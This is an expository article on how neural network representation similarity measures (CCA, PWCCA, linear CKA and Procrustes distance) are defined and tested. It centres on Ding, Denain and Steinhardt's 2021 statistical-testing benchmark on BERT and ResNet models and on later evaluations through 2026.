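# Testing Measures of Representation Similarity: The Work of Jacob Steinhardt's Group

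## How researchers compared neural networks before 2021

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. When a network processes a thousand photographs, the activations in one layer form a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each photograph. This matrix is the layer's representation of the photographs. A similarity measure is a formula that expresses how alike two representations are as a single number.

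Researchers want such a number because a network's outputs reveal little about how it arrives at them. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks can give the same answers from quite different representations. According to their survey, researchers have used the measures to follow a network as it learns, to see what extra width or depth changes, and to compare networks trained with and without labels.

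By 2019, the popular measures of representation similarity gave contradictory results on whether two networks learn the same thing when they differ only in random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights). *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), by Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed judging the measures by whether they track differences in what networks can do. It found that two of the most popular, CKA and PWCCA, fail opposite tests.

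### From neurons to directions

Comparing two matrices entry by entry does not work, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The fifth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in another. As an early remedy, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, matched neurons between separately trained networks one to one, one to many and many to many. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for small sets of neurons in one network that could replace small sets in another, and found almost none, even in layers close to the input.

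The alternative is to compare directions instead of individual neurons. A direction here is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, so it has its own activation on every input. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treated a layer as the space of all such sums and compared two layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an old statistical technique.

Let $A$ be a representation with $p_1$ neurons and $B$ one with $p_2$ neurons, both computed on the same $n$ inputs. We centre each neuron by subtracting its mean over the inputs, then divide the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) so that every representation has norm 1.

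CCA looks for one direction in $A$ and one in $B$ whose activations correlate as strongly as possible. It records that correlation as $\rho_1$, then looks for the next best pair among directions uncorrelated with the ones already found, and so on. The mean CCA distance is

$$d_{\text{CCA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i .$$

This distance does not change under any invertible linear transformation of either representation. Rotating a representation, reordering its neurons, or stretching some directions a thousandfold while shrinking others has no effect on it, as long as no direction shrinks to zero. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it could undo any such transformation.

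CCA gives every direction in a representation equal weight, however much the activations vary along it. Raghu and colleagues give an example in which a layer with 50 directions is compared with two layers that have 200 each. Both larger layers contain the same 50, but the remaining 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA gives identical correlations for the two comparisons. Their method, SVCCA, therefore keeps only the largest principal components of each representation before running CCA, enough to explain 99% of its variance. Principal components are a representation's directions, ordered by how much its activations vary along them, and the "SV" stands for singular vectors. Using SVCCA, they found that layers near the input settle first during training, and that 25 well-chosen directions in a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

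Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, thought a plain mean still counted too much noise. They saw many of the correlations go on changing long after a network's performance had levelled off. The directions that settled early stayed put, while the others kept drifting, which suggests that the network did not need them. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the mean with a weighted one:

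$$d_{\text{PWCCA}}(A,B) = \sum_i w_i\,(1-\rho_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_k \alpha_k}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle| .$$

Here $a_j$ is the row of activations of neuron $j$ in $A$, and $h_i$ is the activation pattern of the $i$-th CCA direction in $A$, scaled to unit length. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original neurons' activity. CCA loses its broad invariance under this weighting, because rotating or stretching $A$ changes the weights. Only reordering the neurons of $A$ or multiplying all its activations by one constant is sure to leave the score unchanged. The weights are also computed from $A$ alone, so swapping $A$ and $B$ can change the score.

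Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Some were trained with the true labels and some with one fixed random relabelling that a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained with true labels resembled each other more than the memorising networks did. Wider networks also resembled each other more than narrow ones, and across pairs of networks the PWCCA distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. These findings depend on how well PWCCA measures similarity.

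### CKA and the quarrel over matching layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that the invariance Raghu's group had wanted was a mistake. They proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives the same score for every full-rank representation of that layer, which makes the score uninformative. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, often have layers that wide. They also argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the largest directions, and that networks with different seeds develop similar large principal components. They concluded that the size of a direction carries information, so a measure should ignore rotations and reflections but not stretching.

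Their own proposal, centered kernel alignment (CKA), avoids matching directions altogether. For each representation, take the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs, which gives an $n \times n$ table of which inputs the network treats as alike: $K = A^\top A$ for the first representation and $L = B^\top B$ for the second. Then measure how well the two tables agree. The linear version multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the size of each table:

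$$d_{\text{CKA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The sum on top equals $\|AB^\top\|_F^2$. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of the neurons leave the distance unchanged, since they preserve every dot product between inputs, and so does multiplying a representation by a constant. Unequal stretching does change it. Kornblith and colleagues also show that linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance the two explain, a fact that matters below.

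They then offered a sanity check. If two networks have the same design but different seeds, each layer in the first should presumably be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the second. Across ten convolutional networks with ten layers each, linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. PWCCA picked it 11.1% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, and mean CCA 1.4%. Someone using CKA would conclude that networks with different seeds build up much the same sequence of representations, while someone using PWCCA would find no such correspondence.

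That wide gap between the measures did not carry over to Transformers, the design behind modern language models. On ten translation models, every measure passed the check. PWCCA found the right sublayer between 87% and 96% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the activations were read, and linear CKA between 74% and 96%. PWCCA scored higher at three of the four places. The check also does not measure what the layers can do, and it assumes that layers at the same depth are the ones that should match, which is reasonable but was not tested there.

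### Procrustes distance

There was an older candidate that most of this work passed over. Kornblith and colleagues discuss it only in an appendix. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings $A$ as close as possible to $B$, and the distance is the squared difference that remains:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(A,B) = \min_{R^\top R = I}\|B - RA\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\|AB^\top\|_* .$$

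The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which give its size along each principal direction. Since both representations have Frobenius norm 1, the distance is $2 - 2\|AB^\top\|_*$ and runs from 0 to 2, whereas the other three run from 0 to 1. By construction, the distance is unaffected by rotations, reflections and reorderings, and the scaling step makes it independent of overall size too. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, as with CKA.

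The 2021 paper by Ding and colleagues arranges neurons as rows, but its formula for this distance uses the nuclear norm of $A^\top B$, which is correct for neurons as columns. The appendix by Kornblith's group derives the formula for that layout; with neurons as rows, the product becomes $AB^\top$. Anyone who implements the printed formula with neurons as rows will get a distance that generally changes if one reorders the neurons of a single network. The paper's instruction to centre each column also assumes that neurons are columns. Klabunde and colleagues define the distance as the square root of the quantity in the 2021 paper, which makes it a proper metric without changing the ordering of pairs.

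### A worked example

Ding and colleagues explain why the measures disagree by considering a simplified case in which two representations have the same directions and differ only in their singular values. The variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value.

In a representation with singular values (10, 3, 3, 3), the three smaller directions together hold about 21% of the variance. Shrinking their singular values to 1 gives (10, 1, 1, 1).

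The mean CCA distance is 0 because every direction still correlates perfectly with its counterpart. For CKA, the numerator is $10^4 + 3\cdot(3\cdot 1)^2 = 10{,}027$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{10{,}243}\cdot\sqrt{10{,}003} \approx 10{,}122$, so the distance is about 0.009. For Procrustes, the sum of the products of singular values is $100 + 9 = 109$ and the product of the two Frobenius norms is $\sqrt{127 \cdot 103} \approx 114.4$, so the distance is $2 - 2\cdot 109/114.4 \approx 0.094$.

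Deleting the three modest directions, by setting their singular values to 0, leaves one of the four correlations, so the mean CCA distance jumps to 0.75. The CKA distance moves to 0.012 and the Procrustes distance to 0.225.

| Change to (10, 3, 3, 3) | Mean CCA (0 to 1) | Linear CKA (0 to 1) | Procrustes (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to (10, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.009 | 0.094 |
| Delete the last three directions | 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.225 |

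The Procrustes and CKA columns are on different scales, so 0.094 and 0.009 are not directly comparable, though even when halved, the Procrustes figures are about five and nine times the CKA ones. Comparing values within each column is safer. Under Procrustes, deleting the three directions is 2.4 times as large a change as shrinking them to a third. Under CKA, it is only about 1.3 times as large, and both changes are close to zero.

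The measures differ because they weight directions by different powers of their variance. When a representation with singular values (10, 3, 3, 3) is compared with itself, every measure reports perfect similarity, but the first direction contributes a different share of the score in each. In mean CCA it contributes a quarter, because all four directions count equally. In Procrustes it contributes 100/127, or 79%, which is its share of the variance. In CKA, which squares the variances, it contributes 10,000/10,243, or 98%. The other three directions together contribute only 2%, so even erasing them changes the CKA score very little. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the same contrast more generally, showing that CKA depends quadratically on the variance of a principal component, while a close relative of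 Procrustes distance depends on it linearly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a compact version, in which CKA sums the squared singular values of the matrix $AB^\top$ and Procrustes sums the singular values themselves.

CKA's insensitivity to low-variance directions is appropriate if those directions are noise. But if a network relies on them for some task, CKA can be near its maximum for two representations even when only one of them supports the task.

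CCA has the opposite problem, because it counts small directions as much as large ones. Suppose two networks share one direction of size 10, and each also has three directions of size 0.1 that are unrelated to the other network's, as leftovers from random starting weights would be. Those three hold 0.03% of the variance. The mean CCA distance is still 0.75, the same as if the three directions were important, while Procrustes gives 0.0006 and CKA practically 0. Ding and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in practice. In their explanation, a new random seed changes the unimportant components, but these tend to stay intact between neighbouring layers of the same network, so CCA finds a layer more similar to its neighbours than to its counterpart in another network.

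The weights in PWCCA help, but perhaps not enough, because in the simplest case, where each neuron lies along exactly one direction, they are proportional to singular values rather than variance. The three stray directions then add only about 0.03 to the distance, but real layers have hundreds of neurons. With 700 stray directions of size 0.1 instead of three, the stray directions account for 6.5% of the variance but receive 87.5% of the weight.

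## The 2021 benchmark and what it found

Ding and colleagues treat a similarity measure as a kind of statistical test, which should separate pairs of representations that are essentially the same from pairs that differ in some important way. Like a medical test, it can be judged by its sensitivity and specificity. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it does not respond to changes that have no such effect. Either property alone is easy to get, since a formula that always gave a large distance would never miss an important change, and one that always gave zero would never raise a false alarm.

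Calculating these rates for a medical test requires knowing who is actually ill. Nobody knows which representations are truly similar, so Ding and colleagues started from two assumptions. The first is that networks that differ only in random seed should have similar representations, since their predictions on ordinary inputs largely agree. The second is that a representation should lose important information as its principal components are removed.

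### Two preliminary tests on BERT

Both tests used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is first pretrained on a large body of text, where it learns to fill in missing words, and then fine-tuned, or trained further, for one task. The "base" size has 12 layers of 768 neurons each. The networks in the preliminary tests had only been pretrained.

For the seed test, Ding and colleagues took two BERT models with different pretraining seeds and computed the distance from each layer of the first to every layer of both. They averaged the results over five pairs of models. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one network is further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed produces a larger distance than moving from the middle of the network to either end. CKA is more specific, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other network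 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Under Procrustes, layer 7 is closer to its counterpart only when the comparison is with layers at least four or five away in its own network.

The deletion test removes principal components from a layer, smallest first, and compares what is left with the original. Because the measures use different scales, Ding and colleagues called a deletion detectable once it changed the representation by more than a new random seed would. To see how much the deletion hurt performance, they trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, a task called SST-2. On BERT's complete last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

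| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probing accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When CKA first detects the deletion, only about 23 of the 768 components remain and the probe has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The singular-value example predicted this weakness. A high detection threshold does not explain it, because changing the random seed affected CKA less than any other measure in the first test. PWCCA was affected most, yet it detected the deletion first.

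### From two tests to a score

The deletion test rewards early detection, but early detection is only a virtue if the deleted components mattered. The seed test has a similar gap, because it counts every response to a new seed as an error without checking whether the two networks behave alike. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced both assumptions with measured behaviour. Their procedure has four steps:

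1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some chosen respect, such as seed or layer depth.
2. Measure one behaviour for each of them, such as probing accuracy, and take the most accurate representation as the reference.
3. For every representation in the set, compute the gap in accuracy between it and the reference, and the distance between them according to the similarity measure.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

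Suppose four representations fall short of the reference by 1, 5, 10 and 17 percentage points, and a measure puts them at distances of 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.60. The gaps have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and the distances have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4. Two of the ranks are off by one, so Spearman's rho is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\cdot 2}{4\cdot 15} = 0.8,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. Kendall's tau, which Ding and colleagues also report, compares the items two at a time. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not, which gives $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Since only the order counts, the measures' different scales do not matter.

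The choice of reference matters because accuracy is a crude summary of behaviour. Two poor models may both score 60% while making quite different mistakes. A good measure should assign them a sizeable distance, but if one of them were the reference, the measure would be penalised for this because their accuracy gap is zero. When the reference is the most accurate model, a larger drop in accuracy is more likely to go with a larger difference from the reference. This argument is weaker when even the best model is poor, as in the third benchmark below.

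Ding and colleagues did not expect any measure to achieve a correlation near 1, because a distance has to reflect every way in which two representations differ, while each benchmark covers one behaviour. They looked for a measure that correlates well across many behaviours.

### The four benchmarks

The first benchmark varies layer depth, using all 12 layers of ten BERT base models with different pretraining seeds, which makes 120 representations. The models came from *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), an earlier paper that Steinhardt co-wrote. The behaviours are probing accuracy on SST-2 and on QNLI, where the probe must decide whether a sentence answers a question. An image version uses the 14 layers of each of five small ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Its probes classify objects in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) and photographed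 house numbers (SVHN).

**Deleted components.** The second benchmark uses the same ten BERT models and deletes between 0 and 767 of the 768 components, at 14 levels. Ding and colleagues repeated this separately for layers 8 to 12 and averaged the results. They left out the earlier layers because probes on them scored little better than chance. The behaviour measured is again probing accuracy on SST-2.

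**Fine-tuning seed.** The third benchmark replaces probes with the accuracy of whole models on unfamiliar inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs, but their accuracy varied much more on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. In one part of HANS, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on this part ranged from 5% to 55%.

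For the fourth benchmark, which varies all training seeds, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT medium models (8 layers of 512 neurons) on MNLI, combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The behaviours are the models' accuracy on two sets of sentence pairs from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). The Antonymy test replaces a word with its opposite, for instance changing "love" to "hate" in a sentence about the Cinderella story, and the model should label the pair a contradiction. The Numerical test changes quantities, so that the model must judge, for instance, whether 350 pounds of cement is less than 750. The image version uses 100 ResNets trained with different seeds and measures their accuracy on CIFAR-10C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to the CIFAR-10 images.

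In the third and fourth benchmarks, accuracy is measured for a whole model, but distance is measured for a single layer. Ding and colleagues therefore computed a correlation for each layer and averaged the results. The table gives Spearman's rho.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Layer depth | QNLI probe | 0.862 | **0.876** | 0.763 |
| 1. Layer depth | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | **0.905** | 0.829 |
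| 2. Deleted components | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | **0.870** |
| 3. Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | **0.568** |
| 4. All training seeds | Antonymy | **0.243** | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| 4. All training seeds | Numerical | 0.071 | **0.122** | 0.031 |
| | *Average, language* | **0.580** | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| 1. Layer depth, images | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | **0.507** | – |
| 1. Layer depth, images | SVHN probe | 0.363 | **0.372** | – |
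| 4. Training seed, images | CIFAR-10C | **0.060** | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no image scores because the image models' layers have more neurons than there were inputs, which rules out CCA. The CIFAR-10C row follows the paper's appendix because the main table swaps two columns in that row, so Procrustes' tau of 0.041 appears as CKA's rho.

The first two benchmarks agree with the preliminary tests. PWCCA ranks last when seed and depth vary, and CKA ranks last when components are removed. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the benchmarks use the same kinds of change as the tests that inspired them. In the first benchmark, depth accounts for most of the differences in accuracy, so a measure can score well mainly by responding to depth.

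Ding and colleagues single out Procrustes for its consistency. It leads on only one of the six language subtasks, where no measure does well, but it never comes last. On the four language subtasks in the first three benchmarks, it is always within 0.02 of the leader, while CKA and PWCCA each lead on two and fall clearly behind on the other two. This consistency is a good reason to choose Procrustes when one does not know in advance which kind of difference will matter.

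The averages are a weaker reason, because they depend on which subtasks they include. Without the deletion benchmark, Procrustes would average 0.523 and CKA 0.518. On the image subtasks, CKA scores slightly higher than Procrustes, 0.312 to 0.303. Ding and colleagues did not test the small differences in the first two benchmarks for significance, because many of the representations come from the same networks and a standard test would treat them as independent.

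### Seeds that change behaviour

The HANS benchmark undermines the preliminary tests' assumption that differences between seeds are only noise. Its 100 models differ only in their seeds, yet some are wrong about almost every HANS pair in the difficult category while others are right about half. A measure that ignored the seed would give these models distances near zero and miss this variation. PWCCA, which failed the seed test for being too responsive to seeds, has the highest average on this benchmark.

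This result does not answer the earlier criticism of PWCCA, because the seed test varied the pretraining seed and the HANS experiment varied only the fine-tuning seed. But it shows that a measure's response to a new seed may be an error in one setting and a correct detection in another, and that one can tell which only from how the models behave.

The averages also hide a large difference between layers:

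| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 |
| 6 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 |

The three measures perform almost equally well in the middle of the network, with CKA slightly ahead at layers 6 and 7. Towards the output, CKA's performance drops while PWCCA's stays fairly steady. Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA tracks this behaviour poorly because the largest directions dominate it. That would fit the pattern if the largest directions near the output mostly encode the answer to the MNLI question, on which any two of the models agree 93% of the time, but the researchers did not test this.

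The researchers used a bootstrap to test whether the differences between measures could be due to chance. For each layer, they drew 100 models at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputed the three correlations. They repeated this 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for the difference between each pair of measures. Their main text concludes that PWCCA beats Procrustes and Procrustes beats CKA at most layers. For Spearman's rho, however, the intervals in their appendix support that full ranking only at layers 9 to 12, the last third of the network, and at layer 10 the interval for PWCCA against Procrustes begins at zero after rounding. At layer 8, PWCCA and Procrustes both beat CKA but cannot be distinguished from each other, and at layers 1 to 7 no difference is clear.

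All the activations in this benchmark came from ordinary MNLI sentences. Ding and colleagues point out that the measures can therefore detect differences in out-of-distribution behaviour without using any out-of-distribution data. This is true of the distances, but the procedure still uses HANS accuracy to choose the reference model. Someone with 100 models and no HANS results could compute the distances between them, but would not know which model to measure from.

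### The benchmark that nearly defeated every measure

When pretraining seeds vary as well, the correlations almost vanish. On the Numerical test, CKA has the highest average correlation, at 0.122. Only four of the 24 combinations of layer and measure reach the 5% significance level, and even that test is too lenient because it ignores that models share pretraining seeds. On CIFAR-10C, the correlation for Procrustes ranges from 0.171 for one type of noise to −0.225 for changes in contrast, where models whose representations are further from the reference model's tend to be closer to it in accuracy.

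Antonymy is a partial exception. Procrustes has a correlation between 0.21 and 0.33 at seven of the eight layers, each nominally significant, and PWCCA reaches 0.346 at layer 6. Ding and colleagues write in their introduction that no measure does statistically better than chance on this challenge set. That describes the Numerical results well, but "weak" is a more accurate description of the Antonymy results, though the same reservation about shared seeds applies.

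Ding and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. The accuracies may vary less than they did on HANS, leaving less variation to detect, or it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning differences at the same time. The second explanation seems at least partly right. The HANS models all started from the same pretrained weights, so their differences arose during a short period of fine-tuning. Models with different pretraining seeds have had far longer to develop differences that may have nothing to do with antonyms. The ResNets, which also had no shared starting point, gave equally poor results. Running HANS on the BERT medium models would help separate the two explanations, but Ding and colleagues do not report doing this.

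Ding and colleagues presented the benchmark as a challenge for future measures. In July 2021, two weeks before the paper appeared, they released code and 44.3 gigabytes of activations, distances and accuracies so that others could score a new measure without training any networks. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, have since reached about 0.41 on Antonymy and 0.20 on Numerical with a measure that combines several layers.

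### Why not compare behaviour directly?

If behaviour is the standard, one could ignore geometry and call two representations similar when they support the same tasks equally well. Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020) had proposed something close to this in *Transferred Discrepancy*. They train a small classifier on each representation for a chosen task and measure how much the two classifiers' predictions differ. This is finer than comparing accuracies, which is how Ding and colleagues describe the method, because two classifiers with equal accuracy can still disagree about individual inputs.

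Ding and colleagues object that a handful of probes may not capture every difference between two representations. For example, in their results, representations with similar probing accuracy on familiar data often belong to models with very different accuracy on unfamiliar data. A measure computed directly from the activations does not depend on a list of tasks, so it can flag a difference that nobody thought to probe for.

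The two approaches are closely related. Feng and colleagues prove that, for representations of equal width, their score averaged over a broad family of linear tasks is a fixed multiple of a CCA distance (the version that averages squared correlations). In this family, every direction is equally likely to matter. Choosing CCA therefore amounts to assuming that tasks are spread evenly across directions, while a measure that favours large directions suits tasks that depend mostly on those.

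The objection about a short list of probes also applies to the benchmark, which can only reveal a measure's mistakes about the behaviours it includes. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a handful of behaviours and model variations. They say other settings might matter, and suggest varying the architecture, the amount of training data and whether the labels are real or shuffled, and testing behaviours such as how readily a network learns new tasks. Their language results all come from two sizes of BERT, and their image results from one small ResNet design.

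## Later tests of the same measures, 2022 to 2026

The first researchers to reuse the 2021 procedure, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), wanted to repair CKA. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, they pointed out that two photographs with similar pixels tend to stay similar in the early layers of almost any network, so two networks can get a high CKA score merely because they processed the same photographs. They made two useless copies of a trained ResNet-18 by adding random noise to every weight. In the first layer, the CKA similarity (one minus the distance) between the two copies was 0.99, while the similarity between the original and a fine-tuned version of it was 0.95.

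Their correction starts from a table of similarities between the raw inputs. It finds the multiple of this table that best fits each network's own similarity table, subtracts that multiple, and computes CKA on what remains. With this correction, the useless copies scored 0.43 and the two related networks scored 0.72.

The team then trained 50 ResNet-18s with different seeds and applied the 2021 procedure to CIFAR-10C, the set of corrupted images. Correcting the flaw in CKA barely improved how well it tracked out-of-distribution accuracy, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.139 to 0.145. The correction helped far more when the training data varied. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on four languages, expecting it to change more for languages less like English. The correlation with this expectation was −0.36 for plain CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version.

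Also in 2022, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving the representation of a single input can drive CKA close to zero while the classes stay separable. A short calculation shows why. If input 1 of $n$ moves a very long way and the others stay put, the CKA similarity between the old and new representations approaches

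$$\frac{K_{11}}{(1-1/n)\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $K$ is the original table of dot products between inputs. Take a layer of ten uncorrelated, equally active neurons and 1,000 inputs of equal size. The limit is then 0.003. If the input moves parallel to the boundary between two classes, a linear classifier still gives every answer it gave before.

Procrustes has the same problem, since its distance in the same example approaches 1.94 out of a possible 2. The mean CCA distance, however, cannot exceed 0.1, because nine of the ten directions still match perfectly. Davari and colleagues concluded that one can often manipulate CKA without changing a model's behaviour much, and they urged caution with measures of this kind.

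### A broader benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures, while the 2021 benchmark compared three. It used 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another), and took most representations from the last hidden layer.

Two of their six tests assume that networks with different outputs should have different representations, which they call grounding by prediction. For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in seed, and compared all 45 pairs. One test correlates representation similarity with the gap in accuracy, and the other correlates it with the difference between the networks' predictions on individual inputs. Neither test can show whether a difference in outputs comes from the representation or from the classifier on top of it.

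The other four tests use grounding by design, in which the researchers build networks that ought to differ in a known way. In three of them, the researchers trained groups of networks and varied the share of training labels that were random (from none to all), how reliably a planted shortcut gave away the label, or how much they altered the training examples to make the networks robust. A good measure should give higher similarities within a group than between groups. In the fourth test, it should give higher similarities for layers close together in one network than for layers far apart. These tests depend on the assumption that the networks learned what the design intended, the same kind of assumption behind the 2021 seed and deletion tests.

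The table shows results for BERT on SST-2 and for ResNet-18 on a 100-class image dataset. The first, second and last rows are rank correlations. The other rows measure how well similarity separates the groups, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: CKA | BERT: PWCCA | ResNet: Procrustes | ResNet: CKA | ResNet: PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
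| Different predictions | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Altered training data | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Across all tests and networks, CKA ranks first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes ranks in the top half for all three, which supports the 2021 argument that it is consistent, but it no longer beats CKA on language as it did in the 2021 tests. CCA-based measures, including PWCCA, do worse overall than the families that Procrustes and CKA belong to.

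The results of the accuracy test on BERT differ most from those of 2021. All three correlations are negative, so more similar representations tended, if anything, to have larger gaps in accuracy. In 2021 the same three measures scored above 0.8 with SST-2 probes, but those representations came from different layers, while in this test only the seed varies.

The test may be partly responsible for the failure. It compares all pairs of models instead of comparing each model with the most accurate one, which brings back the problem that poor models can have equal accuracy but make different mistakes. When Klabunde and colleagues compared individual predictions instead of accuracy, the scores for Procrustes and CKA rose to 0.40 and 0.48, though the score for PWCCA stayed at −0.32.

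Ten seeds are also very few. The benchmark marks accuracy correlations beyond about 0.29 as significant, which is the usual threshold for 45 independent pairs, but these pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task, the BERT scores are 0.28 for Procrustes, 0.18 for CKA and 0.01 for PWCCA, which reverses the order of Procrustes and CKA. Differences of this size are too uncertain to rank the measures.

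How the data is prepared also matters. Procrustes distance is usually computed after scaling the activations to equal overall size. Without that scaling, its score rises from 0.49 to 0.86 at telling apart BERT models trained on true and random labels, and from −0.14 to 0.10 on the accuracy test. The overall size of the activations evidently carried information that the scaling removed.

### Large differences and small ones

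Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) reported much more favourable results for image models in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 models, including convolutional networks, Transformers and a few untrained networks. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representation and recorded its answers on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. They then compared every pair of models separately by representation and by behaviour, including which images each got wrong.

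Procrustes agreed best with behaviour, with a mean correlation of 0.70, followed by linear CKA at 0.64. Linear predictivity, which neuroscientists often use, measures how well a linear formula can predict one representation from another. Its mean correlation was 0.26, and plain CCA's was 0.19.

These results need not contradict the weak correlations for BERT, because the models compared here differ far more from one another. An untrained network behaves very differently from a trained one, and a measure can get much of its score by separating the two. Under Procrustes, the two groups lay 3.70 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 0.53 under CCA. The behavioural measures also separated them strongly. Layer depth had a similar effect in the first 2021 benchmark. Bo and colleagues therefore give good evidence that Procrustes and CKA reflect large differences in behaviour, but much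 less evidence about whether either can distinguish two well-trained networks with different seeds. They also note that their results assume a linear classifier and cover only object recognition.

### Combining the layers of a network

The challenge set from 2021 had defeated measures that compare one layer at a time. In May 2026 Khandait and Gerken tried combining all eight layers of each BERT medium model before comparing the models. Their method has four steps:

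1. For each layer, compute CKA's table of similarities between inputs, and centre it so that every row and column sums to zero.
2. Shrink the entries and add the same small number to each, so that none is negative and every row sums to 1. Each row now gives the probabilities of jumping from one input to every other, with jumps to similar inputs more likely.
3. Multiply the eight tables together. An entry in the product is large if a chain of likely jumps, one per layer, connects the two inputs.
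4. Apply the CKA formula to the two networks' products.

The method is meant to keep similarities that many layers share and weaken those found in only one layer. With a single layer, it reduces to ordinary CKA.

The combined measure reaches a Spearman's rho of 0.41 on Antonymy, where the best earlier average was 0.24, and 0.20 on Numerical, up from 0.12. The published table lists these figures under Kendall's tau, but its two headings appear to be swapped, because the older measures' scores in that column match the rho values from 2021.

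The gain is progress on the benchmark, but the comparison makes it look somewhat larger than it is, because the older scores are averages over eight layers, some much better than others. A rho of 0.20 on Numerical is still weak.

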